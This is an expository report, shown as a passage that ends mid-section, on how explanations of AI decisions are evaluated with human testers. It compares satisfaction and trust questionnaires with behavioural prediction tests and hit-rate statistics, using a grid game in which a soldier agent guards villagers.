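# Evaluating explanations of AI decisions with human testers: ratings, prediction tests and what they cost

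## What is being tested, and two meanings of "subjective" and "objective"

Explainable AI is the branch of AI research that tries to show people why an AI system produces its outputs. Researchers build methods that generate explanations, but they disagree about how to find out whether the explanations work. Some ask people for their opinion of an explanation. Others test whether people who have seen the explanation can predict the system's outputs. Others compare the explanation directly with the system, without involving people.

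*Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) uses a small game as its example. On a grid of tiles, soldiers protect farmers from skeletons, which try to kill everyone else. A computer program controls one of the soldiers. A villager stands in the north-east of the map with a skeleton nearby, and the soldier moves north. Suppose an explanation method gives the reason that the soldier went north to protect the villager from the easternmost skeleton. A person watching the game may find that reason satisfying. She may also be able to predict what the soldier will do next, or what it would have done if the villager had stood three tiles nearer. The reason may also match what went on inside the program, but none of these three things guarantees the others.

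The program that controls the soldier is an agent, an AI system that chooses actions in a sequence of situations. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on the situation it observes. Engineers usually build such agents by reinforcement learning, which *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) describes as a loop in which the agent observes a state, chooses an action, receives a numerical reward and observes the next state. By trial and error, the agent learns a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time. Most games have far too many states for anyone to store the best action for each one, so a neural network approximates the policy instead, and nobody can tell from the numbers inside that network why the agent moves the soldier north.

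An explanation is supposed to improve the watcher's mental model, meaning her picture of how the agent behaves and why. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Qing, Liu and colleagues, 2022) points out that researchers cannot inspect a mental model directly. They have to infer it from what people say and do.

Four forms of explanation are common. A saliency map is a heat map over the input, highlighting the parts of the screen that mattered most to the agent's choice. It can be made by blurring the picture a patch at a time and recording how much the policy changes. When the input is a list of numbers, feature weights score each number's influence on the action. *XRL-Bench* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a software benchmark for comparing such methods, includes a moon-landing game whose state consists of eight numbers and a commercial basketball game whose state consists of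 520, so the amount a reader has to take in varies a great deal.

A text reason is a sentence like the one about the villager. Some programs fill in a template and others write freely. Milani and colleagues warn about reasons that sound plausible but are unconnected to how the agent decided, because they can raise a person's trust without grounds. The last common form is an example of similar behaviour. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) used a video of the agent acting from a similar situation in its training to show viewers what tends to follow.

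### Three levels of evaluation

Whether the reason helped depends on what the person wanted it for. A developer looking for a fault in the soldier needs a different explanation from a player who has to farm while the soldier guards her, so Gyevnar and Towers propose separate tests for debugging and for teamwork. An older scheme, from Doshi-Velez and Kim's *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), sorts evaluations of interpretability into three levels by how close they come to such real uses. They call a system interpretable if its workings can be presented to a person in words or pictures she understands.

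Application-grounded evaluation tests a system with real users doing a real task. If a system is meant to help doctors diagnose patients, doctors use it to diagnose patients, and the researcher measures whether they catch more errors or discover something new. Doshi-Velez and Kim also want to measure how well explanations written by humans help other humans with the same task, as a baseline for the machine's explanations. A less demanding variant gives the experts only part of the task, so sessions are shorter and more people are willing to take part. In the soldier example, a developer would look for an actual bug.

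Human-grounded evaluation keeps the people and simplifies the task. Lay testers can usually do it, so the researcher can recruit more of them and pay each one less. Doshi-Velez and Kim give three examples:

- In a forced choice, testers see two explanations and pick the better one.
- In forward simulation, also called forward prediction, they see an explanation and an input and have to work out what the system will output, whether or not that output is correct.
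- In counterfactual simulation they see an explanation, an input and the output, and have to say what would need to change for the system to produce a different output.

A tester who sees the soldier's situation and names its next move is doing forward simulation.

Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. The researcher computes a formal property that stands in for the quality of an explanation, such as how few features it uses. In the soldier's case, the property might be whether the agent still goes north once the villager's position is removed from its input. These tests avoid the time, expense and ethics approval that experiments with people require. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider them most appropriate when earlier experiments with people have already shown that the type of explanation is understandable. They also accept such tests when a method is still immature or when testing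 on people would be unethical.

That condition matters because Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition of interpretability mentions a human. A computed property can stand in for human understanding only if someone has shown that the two correlate. They proposed to establish this with a large table, with a row for every real task and a column for every method. One cell might record how well a shallow decision tree (a short series of yes-or-no questions) helps doctors identify pneumonia in patients under 30. They conceded that the table would be expensive, since each cell needs an experiment in a real application.

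The three levels do not correspond to the three camps. Doshi-Velez and Kim classify as human-grounded both a forced choice between two explanations, which records a preference, and forward simulation, which has a right answer. A researcher may therefore run a "human-grounded" study without checking what the testers understood.

### Where the vocabulary splits

Writers on explainable reinforcement learning usually mark that difference with the words "subjective" and "objective". Unfortunately they draw the line in two different places.

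Qing and colleagues call an assessment subjective if it rests on human feedback. This includes users' confidence in an explanation and the hit rate, which is the share of test cases in which a tester correctly predicts what the system does. They call an assessment objective if it uses only outputs such as the agent's actions and rewards. Objective assessment covers how well the agent performs, how closely the explanation matches the agent (fidelity), and whether the explanation remains stable under small disturbances. Xiong and colleagues sort evaluations in nearly the same way, by where the data come from. They count satisfaction, trust and hit rates as subjective, and they built their benchmark around objective measures, partly to save the cost of testers.

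Gyevnar and Towers use "subjective" only for what people report about themselves, such as how confident they feel or how well they think they understand. They call a hit rate objective because it records observable behaviour and the experimenter can check it against what the agent did. Their objective tests for debugging, all of which need human testers, also include naming the agent's overall goal and its next sub-goal, and finding a change to the situation that would alter its action.

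Both usages are reasonable. A hit rate depends on who is predicting, and Qing and colleagues worry about that kind of human bias. Equally, a tester's opinion of her own answer cannot make it correct. But the two usages make advice confusing. Xiong and colleagues chose "objective" evaluation and so left out testers, whereas Gyevnar and Towers call for more "objective" evaluation and mean that researchers should recruit testers and set them tasks. Someone who read only the recommendations could easily think that the two groups agreed.

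One study appears in both schemes. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller, Sonenberg and Vetere, 2020) presents a method for answering "why?" and "why not?" questions about an agent, using a model of causes and effects in its environment. Qing and colleagues code the paper for both user prediction and user confidence. Gyevnar and Towers cite it as an example of next-action prediction. They do not discuss its confidence questions, but their definition would clearly make those subjective.

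| What the testers did | Qing and colleagues | Gyevnar and Towers | Plainer term |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predicted the agent's action | Subjective | Objective | Behavioural test |
| Answered questions about their confidence | Subjective | Subjective | Self-report rating |

To avoid the clash, the rest of this report replaces "subjective" and "objective" with the terms in the last column and adds one more, "tester-free metric". A self-report rating is what a tester says about an explanation or a system: satisfaction, trust, confidence, or a feeling of having understood. In a behavioural test, a tester uses an explanation to do a task with a checkable answer. A tester-free metric is a score that a researcher computes from the explanation and the system alone.

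A few measures are still hard to classify. Gyevnar and Towers count the time a tester takes as an objective measure, though a noisy one, while Qing and colleagues mention response time under user confidence. Response time can't be marked right or wrong, so it is best treated as a record that accompanies a behavioural test. The code for user prediction in Qing and colleagues' tables also covers more than its name suggests, because it includes questionnaires in which people state how much they know about the agent's decisions as well as tasks in which they predict them.

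Qing and colleagues' subjective category even includes work with no testers. Many authors only present a case study of their own method and describe why its output makes sense, which Qing and colleagues code as an "informal subjective metric". Nearly every paper they review has this code. In their table of agents designed to be understandable without further explanation, only one paper is coded for user prediction. Counting the "subjective" evaluations in such a table would therefore greatly overstate how often researchers have consulted users.

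### How often researchers test explanations on people

The largest count comes from Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. Working with a professional librarian, they found 18,254 papers and preprints on explainable AI in Scopus, a database of academic literature. A second keyword search cut these to 253 that seemed to involve people in an evaluation. The team read those papers, with three people scoring each one, and discarded 16 as off topic. Of the remaining 237, 128 (54%) reported some kind of human study, which is 0.7% of the original 18,254.

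The 0.7% depends heavily on the second search. It looked only at titles and abstracts, and it required a word such as "human", "user" or "end-user" just before a word such as "experiment", "test", "trial", "evaluation", "validation", "feedback" or "interview". It would miss "user study", because "study" is not on the list, and neither is "participants". It would also miss an abstract that says "we evaluated the method with users" instead of "user evaluation", because the words are in the wrong order, and any paper that describes its experiment only in the body of the text. Nobody on the team read the other 18,001 papers to see how many human studies the search had missed.

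The first search also has gaps. It required a word like "explainable" next to "AI", "machine learning" or an equivalent, or else the abbreviation "XAI". A search on the same terms would miss the study by Towers and colleagues, which had 100 participants, because its title and abstract refer to explainable reinforcement learning and contain none of those combinations. Suh and colleagues also excluded workshop papers, review articles and work in other languages. They acknowledge that their pool includes some scientific papers that use explanations to make discoveries, where there is no particular reason to test the explanations on users, but they think such papers are a small minority.

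Suh and colleagues anticipated the objection that their search was too narrow, and reply that even if it had missed nine in every ten studies, the true figure would be only 7%. But smaller surveys give higher figures. Suh and colleagues themselves cite a review by Nauta and others in which one in five of 300 papers from leading conferences evaluated with actual users, and one by Wells and Bednarz in which eight of 25 papers on explaining reinforcement learning had some user testing. Towers and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by Milani and her co-authors in which 16 of 74 papers on explaining reinforcement learning, or about 22%, included a user study.

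These samples differ in kind, and the ones on reinforcement learning may not represent the wider field. Still, they suggest that 0.7% is much too low for papers that propose a new explanation method, and that roughly one in five is a better working estimate. The 128 studies are best treated as a minimum. By either estimate, researchers publish most methods without testing them on people.

Even some of the 128 papers ran only minimal tests. Suh and colleagues counted any paper that ran a human experiment on its method, and they report that many of the evaluations only asked people whether they thought the output was explainable, yes or no, or which of two explanations they preferred when one was plainly worse. Thirteen of the papers do not give the number of participants. Suh and colleagues did not count how many of the 128 gave their testers a task with a checkable answer.

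## The case for asking users: satisfaction, trust and confidence

In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) hold that a statement is an explanation only for a particular person, depending on what she already knows, what she needs and what she is trying to do. On this view, nobody can judge an explanation properly without consulting its intended user, so researchers ask users for ratings.

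Some of the things people want from explanations are states of mind. Hoffman and colleagues list the questions that lead users to seek an explanation and the goal behind each one. Users who ask how a system works want the satisfaction of having understood it, those who ask what it will do next want to feel able to trust it, and those who ask why it did not do something else want to settle their curiosity. A loan applicant may never need to predict another of the bank's decisions, but she can reasonably want to feel informed about the decision on her own loan. What she believes about the reason for that decision will also affect whether she contests it.

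Willingness to use a system matters too. Hoffman and colleagues recall that developers built the first systems that provided explanations because doctors would not accept the diagnoses of early medical programs on faith. They suggest that the most direct test of an explainable system may be how easily its intended users can be persuaded to adopt it. Hein, Ullrich and Diefenbach, in *Development and validation of the TechTra Scales*, also treat users' experience of a technology's transparency as shaping trust, satisfaction and use. Their questionnaire covers how transparent people find a technology and how much transparency they need.

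If an explanation is meant to produce a state of mind, such as trust, users' behaviour is only indirect evidence that it worked. A player who farms under the soldier's guard may stay close to it because she trusts it or because she has nowhere else to hide, and a questionnaire can distinguish these reasons. Her answers may not accurately reflect what she has understood, but nobody is better placed to say whether she feels informed.

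### Where satisfaction fits in

According to Hoffman and colleagues, initial instruction gives users a first mental model of the system. Good, satisfying explanations then improve that model, which leads to appropriate trust and better performance. They suggest measuring satisfaction with a questionnaire, the mental model with tasks such as prediction or drawing a diagram, trust with a scale, and performance by success at the actual job. They also provide a short checklist on which users tick their reasons for wanting an explanation.

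They present this chain as a hypothesis. They warn that people sometimes overestimate how well they understand complex systems, so a satisfied user may still have a faulty mental model. They therefore recommend using several kinds of measure together. A researcher who cites their work but measures only satisfaction omits most of the scheme.

They also distinguish satisfaction from what they call goodness. Goodness is a judgement that researchers make in advance, without a particular user in mind. Their checklist has seven yes-or-no questions, covering whether the explanation:

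- helps the reader understand the system
- is satisfying
- is detailed enough
- is complete enough
- helps her use the system
- tells her how accurate or reliable it is
- tells her how trustworthy it is

People who did not build the system should fill in the first form. Users give their satisfaction ratings on the second form after working with the system. The two forms cover nearly the same features, but an explanation can easily pass the first and fail the second, for instance if it is complete and precise but far too technical for the users.

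People have to fill in the checklist, but they don't have to be users, which helps when there are many explanations to assess. A program that explains every move of a game, for example, soon produces more explanations than users could rate. According to *Position* (2020), a workshop paper on measuring explanations, satisfaction methods work reasonably well for one or a few explanations, but larger-scale evaluation needs better goodness methods.

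### The Explanation Satisfaction Scale

Hoffman and colleagues define satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system. Their scale consists of eight statements. In paraphrase, the tester rates how far she agrees that:

1. she understands from the explanation how the system works
2. the explanation is satisfying
3. it has enough detail
4. it seems complete
5. it tells her how to use the system
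6. it is useful for what she wants to do
7. it shows her how accurate the system is
8. it lets her judge when to trust the system and when not to.

She answers each from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly), with 3 as neutral, so her eight answers total between 8 and 40. Some of the statements could be checked. For example, a tester who agrees with the seventh should be able to say roughly how accurate the system is, but the scale records only her agreement.

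To validate the scale, Hoffman and colleagues first asked whether its items were relevant. At a meeting of explainable AI researchers sponsored by DARPA, the US military's research agency, 35 people rated each of nine draft items as essential, useful but not essential, or unnecessary. Hoffman and colleagues converted the answers to a ratio from −1 to +1. The averages for different professional groups ran from 0.43 to 0.60, which they took as reasonably high agreement, although they cite 0.50 as the critical value. The count was lenient because it treated "useful" answers the same as "essential" ones. The raters were also mostly researchers, so the exercise shows that specialists found the items relevant, but not that users' answers mean what researchers think they mean.

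The fourth item in the draft said that the explanation contained irrelevant details. Many raters found this item confusing, and Hoffman and colleagues dropped it. It was the only item on which agreement meant dissatisfaction, so a tester who agrees with everything out of politeness now gets the top score.

They then checked internal consistency, which is how closely answers to the different items rise and fall together. They used the usual statistic, Cronbach's alpha, and report a value of 0.86. Values near 1 mean high consistency, so this is a good result, but eight rewordings of one bad question would also produce a high alpha.

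The most important test was whether good explanations scored higher on the scale than bad ones. Experts wrote good explanations of how cruise control works, how computers predict hurricanes and how phones give directions, and the researchers wrote bad ones with gaps, irrelevant details and errors. Eight students and junior researchers rated them. The good explanations averaged 42.75 and the bad ones 30.00. The difference was large, but with so few raters it did not reach the usual threshold for statistical significance (p < .08).

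Two of the printed numbers also look wrong. The test statistic, F = .455, is far too small for that p-value, but 4.55 would fit, so someone probably misplaced a decimal point. And 42.75 is higher than the maximum total of 40, so either the raters used a different version of the scale or the figure is wrong. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that the scale is valid, but their evidence shows little more than that it is a plausible questionnaire.

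Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues later published the scheme in a journal paper, *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), which describes the scales in enough detail for other researchers to use. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) provides some further evidence about what satisfaction ratings measure. People rated explanations in 30 scenarios, and those who were more satisfied also gave higher ratings for feasibility, consistency, completeness and trust. Satisfaction was highest when people found the explanation neither too simple nor too complex. These qualities may make an explanation satisfying, or people may form a general impression and rate everything to match. It is hard to tell which when the same people give all the ratings.

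*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) found stronger evidence of overlap. It tested explanations for fake-review detection with 166 participants and a different questionnaire, and the estimated correlation between satisfaction and understandability was about .99. The researchers still treated the two as separate because earlier work does, but participants hardly distinguished them in their answers. This fits Hoffman and colleagues' definition of satisfaction as a feeling of understanding. High scores on both therefore count as roughly one favorable result.

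### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust is harder to measure because researchers use the word for several things. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) adopts the most common definition in AI research, which treats trust as an attitude. A person who trusts a system expects it to help her reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she is vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour of following the system, which researchers can measure by showing people its recommendation and recording how often they change their own answer. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) similarly distinguishes perceived trust, which people report, from demonstrated trust, which they show through their behaviour.

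Scharowski and colleagues conclude that a study that measures only reliance has not measured trust. This is probably the best argument for a trust questionnaire. But because trust and reliance are different, a trust score can't show whether people would follow the system.

More trust is better only if the system deserves it. A person's trust is calibrated when it matches how trustworthy the system is. If she trusts the system too much, she will accept its mistakes, and if she trusts it too little, she will ignore good advice. Suppose an explanation raises the average trust score from 3.2 to 4.0. This is an improvement if the system is reliable and a failure if it is wrong half the time. To tell which, a researcher has to know how reliable the system is, and preferably also what people do when it makes a mistake.

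Hoffman and colleagues recommend a trust scale for explainable AI, also with eight items scored from 1 to 5. The items cover whether users are confident in the system, find it predictable, reliable and fast, feel safe relying on it, are wary of it, think it does better than a novice, and like using it for decisions. They want researchers to give the scale only to people who have used the system for a while, and to repeat it because trust changes with experience. In 2018 they did not test the scale themselves, but argued that it was reliable because its items resembled those in older scales.

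Scharowski and colleagues did test it, along with the most widely used trust scale in AI research, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury developed for automation in 2000. They showed videos to 1,485 people in the United States. In two of the videos, a driverless car either travelled safely through a city or seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian. In the other two, a chatbot either answered simple questions correctly or claimed that the sky was brown. Each participant saw one car and one chatbot, one of them trustworthy and the other not, and filled in both scales after each video.

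Answers to Hoffman and colleagues' scale fitted a single underlying attitude fairly well, with an alpha of .95. Answers to the older scale, which has seven positive items and five negative ones, such as "The AI is deceptive", fitted less well. Its developers had treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one dimension. The fit was much better when Scharowski and colleagues separated the two and removed two items, although one of their three main measures of fit still missed its cut-off.

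A single trust score can hide changes in both trust and suspicion. Suppose an explanation makes people one point more trusting on each of the seven positive items and one point more suspicious on each of the five negative items. After the researcher reverses the negative items, the gains and losses mostly cancel, and the average rises by only 0.17 on a seven-point scale. The participants in this study only watched videos and did not have to depend on any of the systems, so the results support the scales as measures of attitude but do not show how well they predict reliance.

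### The scales in use

Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025) used both kinds of scale in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* to test Unsupervised DeepView, a visual explanation method that two of them had developed. It draws a map of a whole data set, with example images, to show where the system is uncertain or easy to fool.

The study recruited German speakers online and kept 196 after removing unusable records. Participants imagined that they ran a company and had to choose between programs that read handwritten digits. One group of 96 saw only accuracy figures, and the other 100 also saw the maps. Participants then filled in a German translation of the Explanation Satisfaction Scale and a version of the trust scale by Jian and colleagues, with trust and distrust scored separately. The first group answered about the figures and the second about the maps.

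The maps did not increase satisfaction. The groups differed by 0.11 points on the five-point scale (p = .248). The standard error Newen and colleagues report gives a 95% interval from about 0.08 points in one direction to 0.29 in the other, so a large difference is unlikely. Trust did not differ significantly either. People mistrusted the maps slightly more, and Newen and colleagues call this result statistically significant, but its p-value was .070 and they had set their threshold at .05. A technical error also removed one of the trust items.

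They also conclude that the maps help to calibrate trust, because people who used them to compare two programs gave better ratings to the one the researchers had designed to be less uncertain. It averaged 2.91 against 3.51 on a six-point scale where lower is better. Ranking the programs correctly is a necessary part of calibration, but nobody had to decide whether to accept a particular output. The study therefore did not test whether people would follow the program when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong.

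The open questions were arguably more useful than the scales. Several participants wrote that the background colours on the map confused them, so Newen and colleagues recommend simpler colour schemes. A developer can act on answers like these, but she would have learned only that something was wrong from a low average rating or a low hit rate.

### What a higher score means

Suppose two groups of testers rate two explanations of the soldier's move on the Explanation Satisfaction Scale. Explanation A averages 4.1 and explanation B averages 3.6, a difference of half a point per item, or four points in the total score.

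With too few testers, the difference in satisfaction could be due to chance. Newen and colleagues' results imply that individual satisfaction scores had a standard deviation of about 0.66. If scores from the soldier's testers vary as much, and 50 testers rate each explanation, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 0.24 to 0.76. With ten testers each, it runs from about −0.12 to 1.12, so B might be the more satisfying explanation.

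With 50 testers randomly assigned to each explanation, the researcher can conclude that A left people more satisfied than B did and that similar people would probably react the same way. If the purpose was for players to feel informed, A is the better explanation. She should still look at the separate items, because the half-point difference could come from a small advantage on all eight, or from a two-point advantage on two, such as detail and completeness, with no difference on the rest.

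The scores do not show that A's testers understand the soldier better or could predict its next move. A fluent but empty reason might also score 4.1. They also do not show that A matches what happened inside the program, or that players will rely on the soldier at the right times.

Satisfaction ratings don't show whether a score of 4.1 is good. Hoffman and colleagues distinguish measures from the thresholds people use to judge them. For example, a 90% success rate would be worrying for a surgeon who treats carpal tunnel syndrome but remarkable for one who operates on spines. Hoffman and colleagues set no pass mark for their satisfaction scale, so anyone who wants one has to decide what the application requires.

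### Wording and survey design

Gyevnar and Towers complain that researchers often apply Hoffman and colleagues' recommendations "without foundations in experimental survey design", which can introduce errors and bias. They add that ratings may be more sensitive than behavioural tests to who the testers are and how each question is phrased. They don't report an experiment that shows this, but studies that have changed the questions are easy to find.

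The eighth item of the original satisfaction scale is about knowing when to trust the system and when not to. The English version printed by Newen and colleagues is about knowing how trustworthy the system is. A tester could easily agree with one and not the other, since she can know how good a system is overall without knowing which of its outputs to doubt. The sixth item originally referred to "my goals", but the version in *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) refers to "the intended goals", which might be somebody else's. Studies can also use the same label for different things. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, "understandability" meant that the tester had understood the phrasing, and the researchers included it mainly to filter out people with poor English.

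Researchers can respond by using a validated scale and keeping its wording unchanged. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications alter the validated questionnaires they use. They recommend testing a scale again after any change, which researchers rarely do. They did so themselves after replacing "system" with "AI" in the scale they used. Fixed wording makes studies easier to compare. It also helps when a single study compares two explanations, because a question that inflates ratings will probably do so for both and affect the difference less than the averages.

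Validated wording addresses only part of the complaint. It doesn't help if the testers are unlike the intended users, or if the researcher treats satisfaction as proof of understanding. Better questionnaires also can't resolve Gyevnar and Towers' main objection, which is that researchers call an explanation successful because of its ratings without testing whether it serves its purpose.

They still want researchers to collect ratings alongside behavioural tests, partly to see whether people's confidence matches their accuracy. Suppose two players both wrongly predict that the soldier will stay beside the villager. One is unsure and keeps an escape route open, while the other is certain and carries on farming as the skeleton approaches. Both have the same hit rate, so the researcher would have to ask how confident each player was to learn which one the explanation had put in danger.

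## The case for testing what users can predict: how a hit rate is computed

The player who goes on farming is in danger because she is wrong about what the soldier will do. Advocates of behavioural tests want evaluations to look for that kind of error directly. Evaluators can't see her mental model, but she uses it whenever she predicts the soldier's next move. If the model is good, she will usually predict correctly even in a situation she has never seen, but if she has only memorised some past moves, or has accepted a plausible story about the soldier, she will start making mistakes when the situation changes.

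Qing and colleagues infer that testing a user's mental model also tests the explanation that produced it. They also cite a stronger view from Kim and others, who define explainability as the degree to which people can consistently predict a model's results. If that definition is right, a prediction test measures explainability itself.

Gyevnar and Towers have a more practical reason. They want researchers to measure what they call actionability, an explanation's ability to change what people do. If players farm in the same places with or without an explanation, the explanation was not actionable, however much they liked it.

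Prediction tests also have an advantage over questionnaires when testers are polite or gullible. Politeness can raise a satisfaction score, but it won't help a tester predict the soldier's next move. If testers believe a false explanation that the soldier protects the villager, when it actually chases the nearest skeleton, they will predict the wrong move whenever that skeleton is far from the villager. In many other situations both goals lead to the same move, so the researcher can detect the false explanation only by including situations where the moves differ.

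### The protocol

A typical experiment goes like this:

1. Testers learn the rules of the game and watch the agent play. One group also receives explanations of what it does.
2. The researcher picks situations that the testers have not seen and records the agent's action in each.
3. Testers see each situation up to the moment before the agent acts, and choose its next action from a list.
4. The researcher compares every answer with the recorded action.
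5. She compares the group that had explanations with a control group that did everything else in the same way without them.

The test needs new situations because testers could answer the old ones from memory. It also needs a control group because people learn a good deal about an agent just by watching it. If testers with and without explanations both predict 68% of the soldier's moves, the explanations have added nothing to the hit rate. The researcher should assign testers to the groups at random, since otherwise the group with explanations might contain better players.

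Researchers also have to decide whether testers can see an explanation while they predict. If testers see explanations only in the learning phase, the test measures what they learned and can apply to a new case. In Gyevnar and Towers' formal version, as in Doshi-Velez and Kim's forward simulation, testers see the explanation while they predict. This measures whether people can follow an explanation to the right conclusion, which is easier, and it creates a problem if the explanation mentions the action.

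### Computing the hit rate

As a formula, the hit rate H is:

H = (1/N) × Σ 1[pᵢ = aᵢ]

Here N is the number of predictions, pᵢ is the action the tester predicted in case i, and aᵢ is the action the agent took. The expression 1[pᵢ = aᵢ] equals 1 if the prediction matches the action and 0 if it doesn't.

Qing and colleagues print a different formula for the "hit rate". It appears to average the squared difference between the predicted and actual actions over all trials. With two actions coded 0 and 1, the squared difference is 0 for a hit and 1 for a miss, so the formula gives the miss rate, and a perfect tester scores 0.

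With more actions, the result depends on how the researcher numbered them. Suppose north is 1, south is 2, east is 3, west is 4 and attack is 5, and the soldier goes north. A tester who answers "south" adds 1 to the total and a tester who answers "attack" adds 16, though both answers are wrong. Swapping the numbers for south and attack would swap the penalties. Squared differences make sense for actions that are quantities, such as a steering angle, but even then they measure error, so a lower score is better. For a list of separate actions, researchers should use the first formula.

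### A worked example

Suppose testers make 50 predictions about Gyevnar and Towers' soldier and get 34 right, a hit rate of 68%. The soldier has five possible actions (it can move in four directions or attack), so the chance level is 20%, and 68% looks impressive.

But suppose the soldier goes north in 60% of the test situations. A tester who always answered "north" would score 60% without knowing when or why it goes north. Even a tester who answered at random, saying "north" 60% of the time and choosing equally among the other answers the rest of the time, would score 40%, twice the chance level.

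To compare testers with a baseline strategy, researchers can rescale the hit rate as (H − c)/(1 − c), where H is the testers' hit rate and c is the baseline's. The result is 0 if testers match the baseline and 1 if they are always right.

| Baseline | Hit rate of baseline (c) | Rescaled score for 34 hits in 50 | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guessing evenly among five actions | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.43 to 0.74 |
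| Always answering "north" | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.15 to 0.48 |

The intervals are calculated from the 95% confidence interval for the hit rate, which runs from about 54% to 79% by Wilson's method, a standard one for proportions. The testers were clearly not guessing evenly, since this interval excludes 20%, but it includes 60%, so these 50 answers are not enough to establish that they knew more than the soldier's most common move. The calculation assumes that the answers are independent. If five testers gave ten answers each, one confused tester could spoil ten answers, and the real uncertainty would be larger.

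A researcher can choose ten test situations for each action so that testers can't score well just by guessing the most common move. Always answering "north" would then score only 20%. But the test would no longer resemble the game. Even if the soldier rarely attacks, a fifth of the questions will be about attacks, so the hit rate won't show how often players would be right during a game. The researcher can instead keep the natural mix of actions and report a separate hit rate for each one.

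The researcher needs the control group to tell whether the explanation helped, because neither baseline shows this. If the control group made 50 predictions and got 29 right, its hit rate was 58%, and the explanation seems to have added ten percentage points. The 95% interval for this difference runs from about −9 to 29 points, so a researcher who expects a ten-point gain needs many more answers.

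Perfect understanding may not produce a perfect score either, because some policies choose actions at random with fixed probabilities. If the soldier goes north with probability 0.7 in some situation, a tester who knew its policy exactly would still be right only 70% of the time there.

### Choosing the question

Next-action prediction is the simplest of the five measures that Gyevnar and Towers propose for debugging. The examples in this table are theirs.

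| Measure | Question about the soldier | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Next action | Will it go north, south, east or west, or attack? | May be easy to guess, and reveals little about a long plan |
| Overall goal | Does it want to protect the villager, only kill skeletons, or die as soon as possible? | Needs a separately trained agent for each goal |
| Next sub-goal | Is it heading for the nearest bridge, the skeleton in front of it or the skeletons' cave? | No agreed definition of a sub-goal |
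| Change of situation | Would it act differently if the nearest skeleton disappeared, or if the villager stood elsewhere? | Finding the smallest sufficient change takes a lot of computation |
| Time taken | How long did the tester need to answer? | Very noisy |

A prediction of the agent's next action is easy to check, because the researcher only has to run the policy. But an agent may take thousands of actions to reach a goal, and a developer studying them one at a time would have to read hundreds of explanations and might still not see what the agent was trying to achieve. Gyevnar and Towers suggest asking testers to predict several actions in a row, or the action that the agent would consider worst. Asking for several makes lucky guesses rare. If the agent has five actions to choose from at each step, a tester guessing at random will get the next three all right about once in 125 attempts.

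A researcher can test whether people can name an agent's overall goal by writing several reward functions (the rules that award an agent its points) and training an agent on each. Testers watch one of the agents and pick its goal from a list. Some of the goals should be strange, such as dying quickly, so that testers can't succeed just by assuming the agent is sensible. Towers and colleagues later built an experiment on this task. But the answer key lists what the researcher rewarded, and a badly trained agent may have learned to do something else.

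Sub-goals fall between these extremes and are probably closest to what a player wants to know. But Gyevnar and Towers know of no objective way to establish an agent's true sub-goal. Researchers may therefore have to label situations by hand, and a tester who disagrees with a label could be right about the agent.

The fourth task is counterfactual prediction, which Doshi-Velez and Kim call counterfactual simulation. The researcher asks testers for a change to the situation that would lead the policy to choose a different action, which may be any other action or a particular one. Testers can choose from a list of altered situations or edit the game themselves, and the researcher checks each answer by running the policy on the altered version. In Gyevnar and Towers' example, moving the villager three tiles nearer to the soldier draws the easternmost skeleton away to the north-west, which gives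 the soldier time to attack the nearest skeleton. A tester needs to know the game well to predict that. Researchers also use counterfactual questions to test the explanations that language models give for their own answers.

Each task gives some explanations an unfair advantage or disadvantage. If an explanation includes the soldier's next action, a tester can copy it, so researchers who test next-action prediction have to remove that information even where a user would find it helpful. A description of the agent's full goal reveals the answer to the goal question. A common form of explanation, which describes what change would have made the soldier attack, reveals the answer to the counterfactual question. Sub-goal prediction has the same problem, because an ordinary explanation such as "it went north to cross the nearest bridge" includes the sub-goal. Gyevnar and Towers think this task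 avoids the problem, since knowing the next action or the final goal does not settle the sub-goal.

Showing explanations only in the learning phase avoids most of this problem. A tester may read that the soldier went north in one situation, but she still has to predict what it will do in the next.

Gyevnar and Towers treat the time taken as a rough sign of mental effort and suggest checking whether correct answers come faster than wrong ones. Some researchers also count speed towards the quality of a prediction. Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2025) decided against this in *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*. They wanted testers to think carefully, and expected a speed bonus to penalise people who like to read all the information before they decide.

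### Giving partial credit

A hit rate counts all misses equally. This loses little information when the soldier has five actions, but Koujalgi and colleagues mention a version of the strategy game StarCraft II in which an agent has about 10²⁶ legal actions at each step, so almost every prediction would be a miss. If nearly everyone misses a question (a floor effect) or nearly everyone gets it right (a ceiling effect), its results can't be used to tell a good explanation from a bad one.

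Koujalgi and colleagues encountered both effects with a much smaller game. It resembles noughts and crosses, but the board has 36 squares and the first player to get four in a row wins. Before each move, the agent estimates its chances of winning and losing for every square, and the square's value is the difference between the two. The study recruited 86 people who were not studying computer science and divided them into eight groups. Each group saw a different combination of three displays of the agent's estimates, and one group saw none. Everyone watched the agent play three games and then predicted four of its moves in another.

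Of the 86 testers, 10 predicted the first move correctly, 3 the second, 3 the third and 80 the fourth. Guessing evenly among the squares would produce two or three hits, so the testers did about as well as chance on the second and third moves. But on the second move, about 62% of them chose the same square, which was one of the four that the agent valued most. Their predictions counted as misses even though they had a fairly good idea of which squares the agent valued highly.

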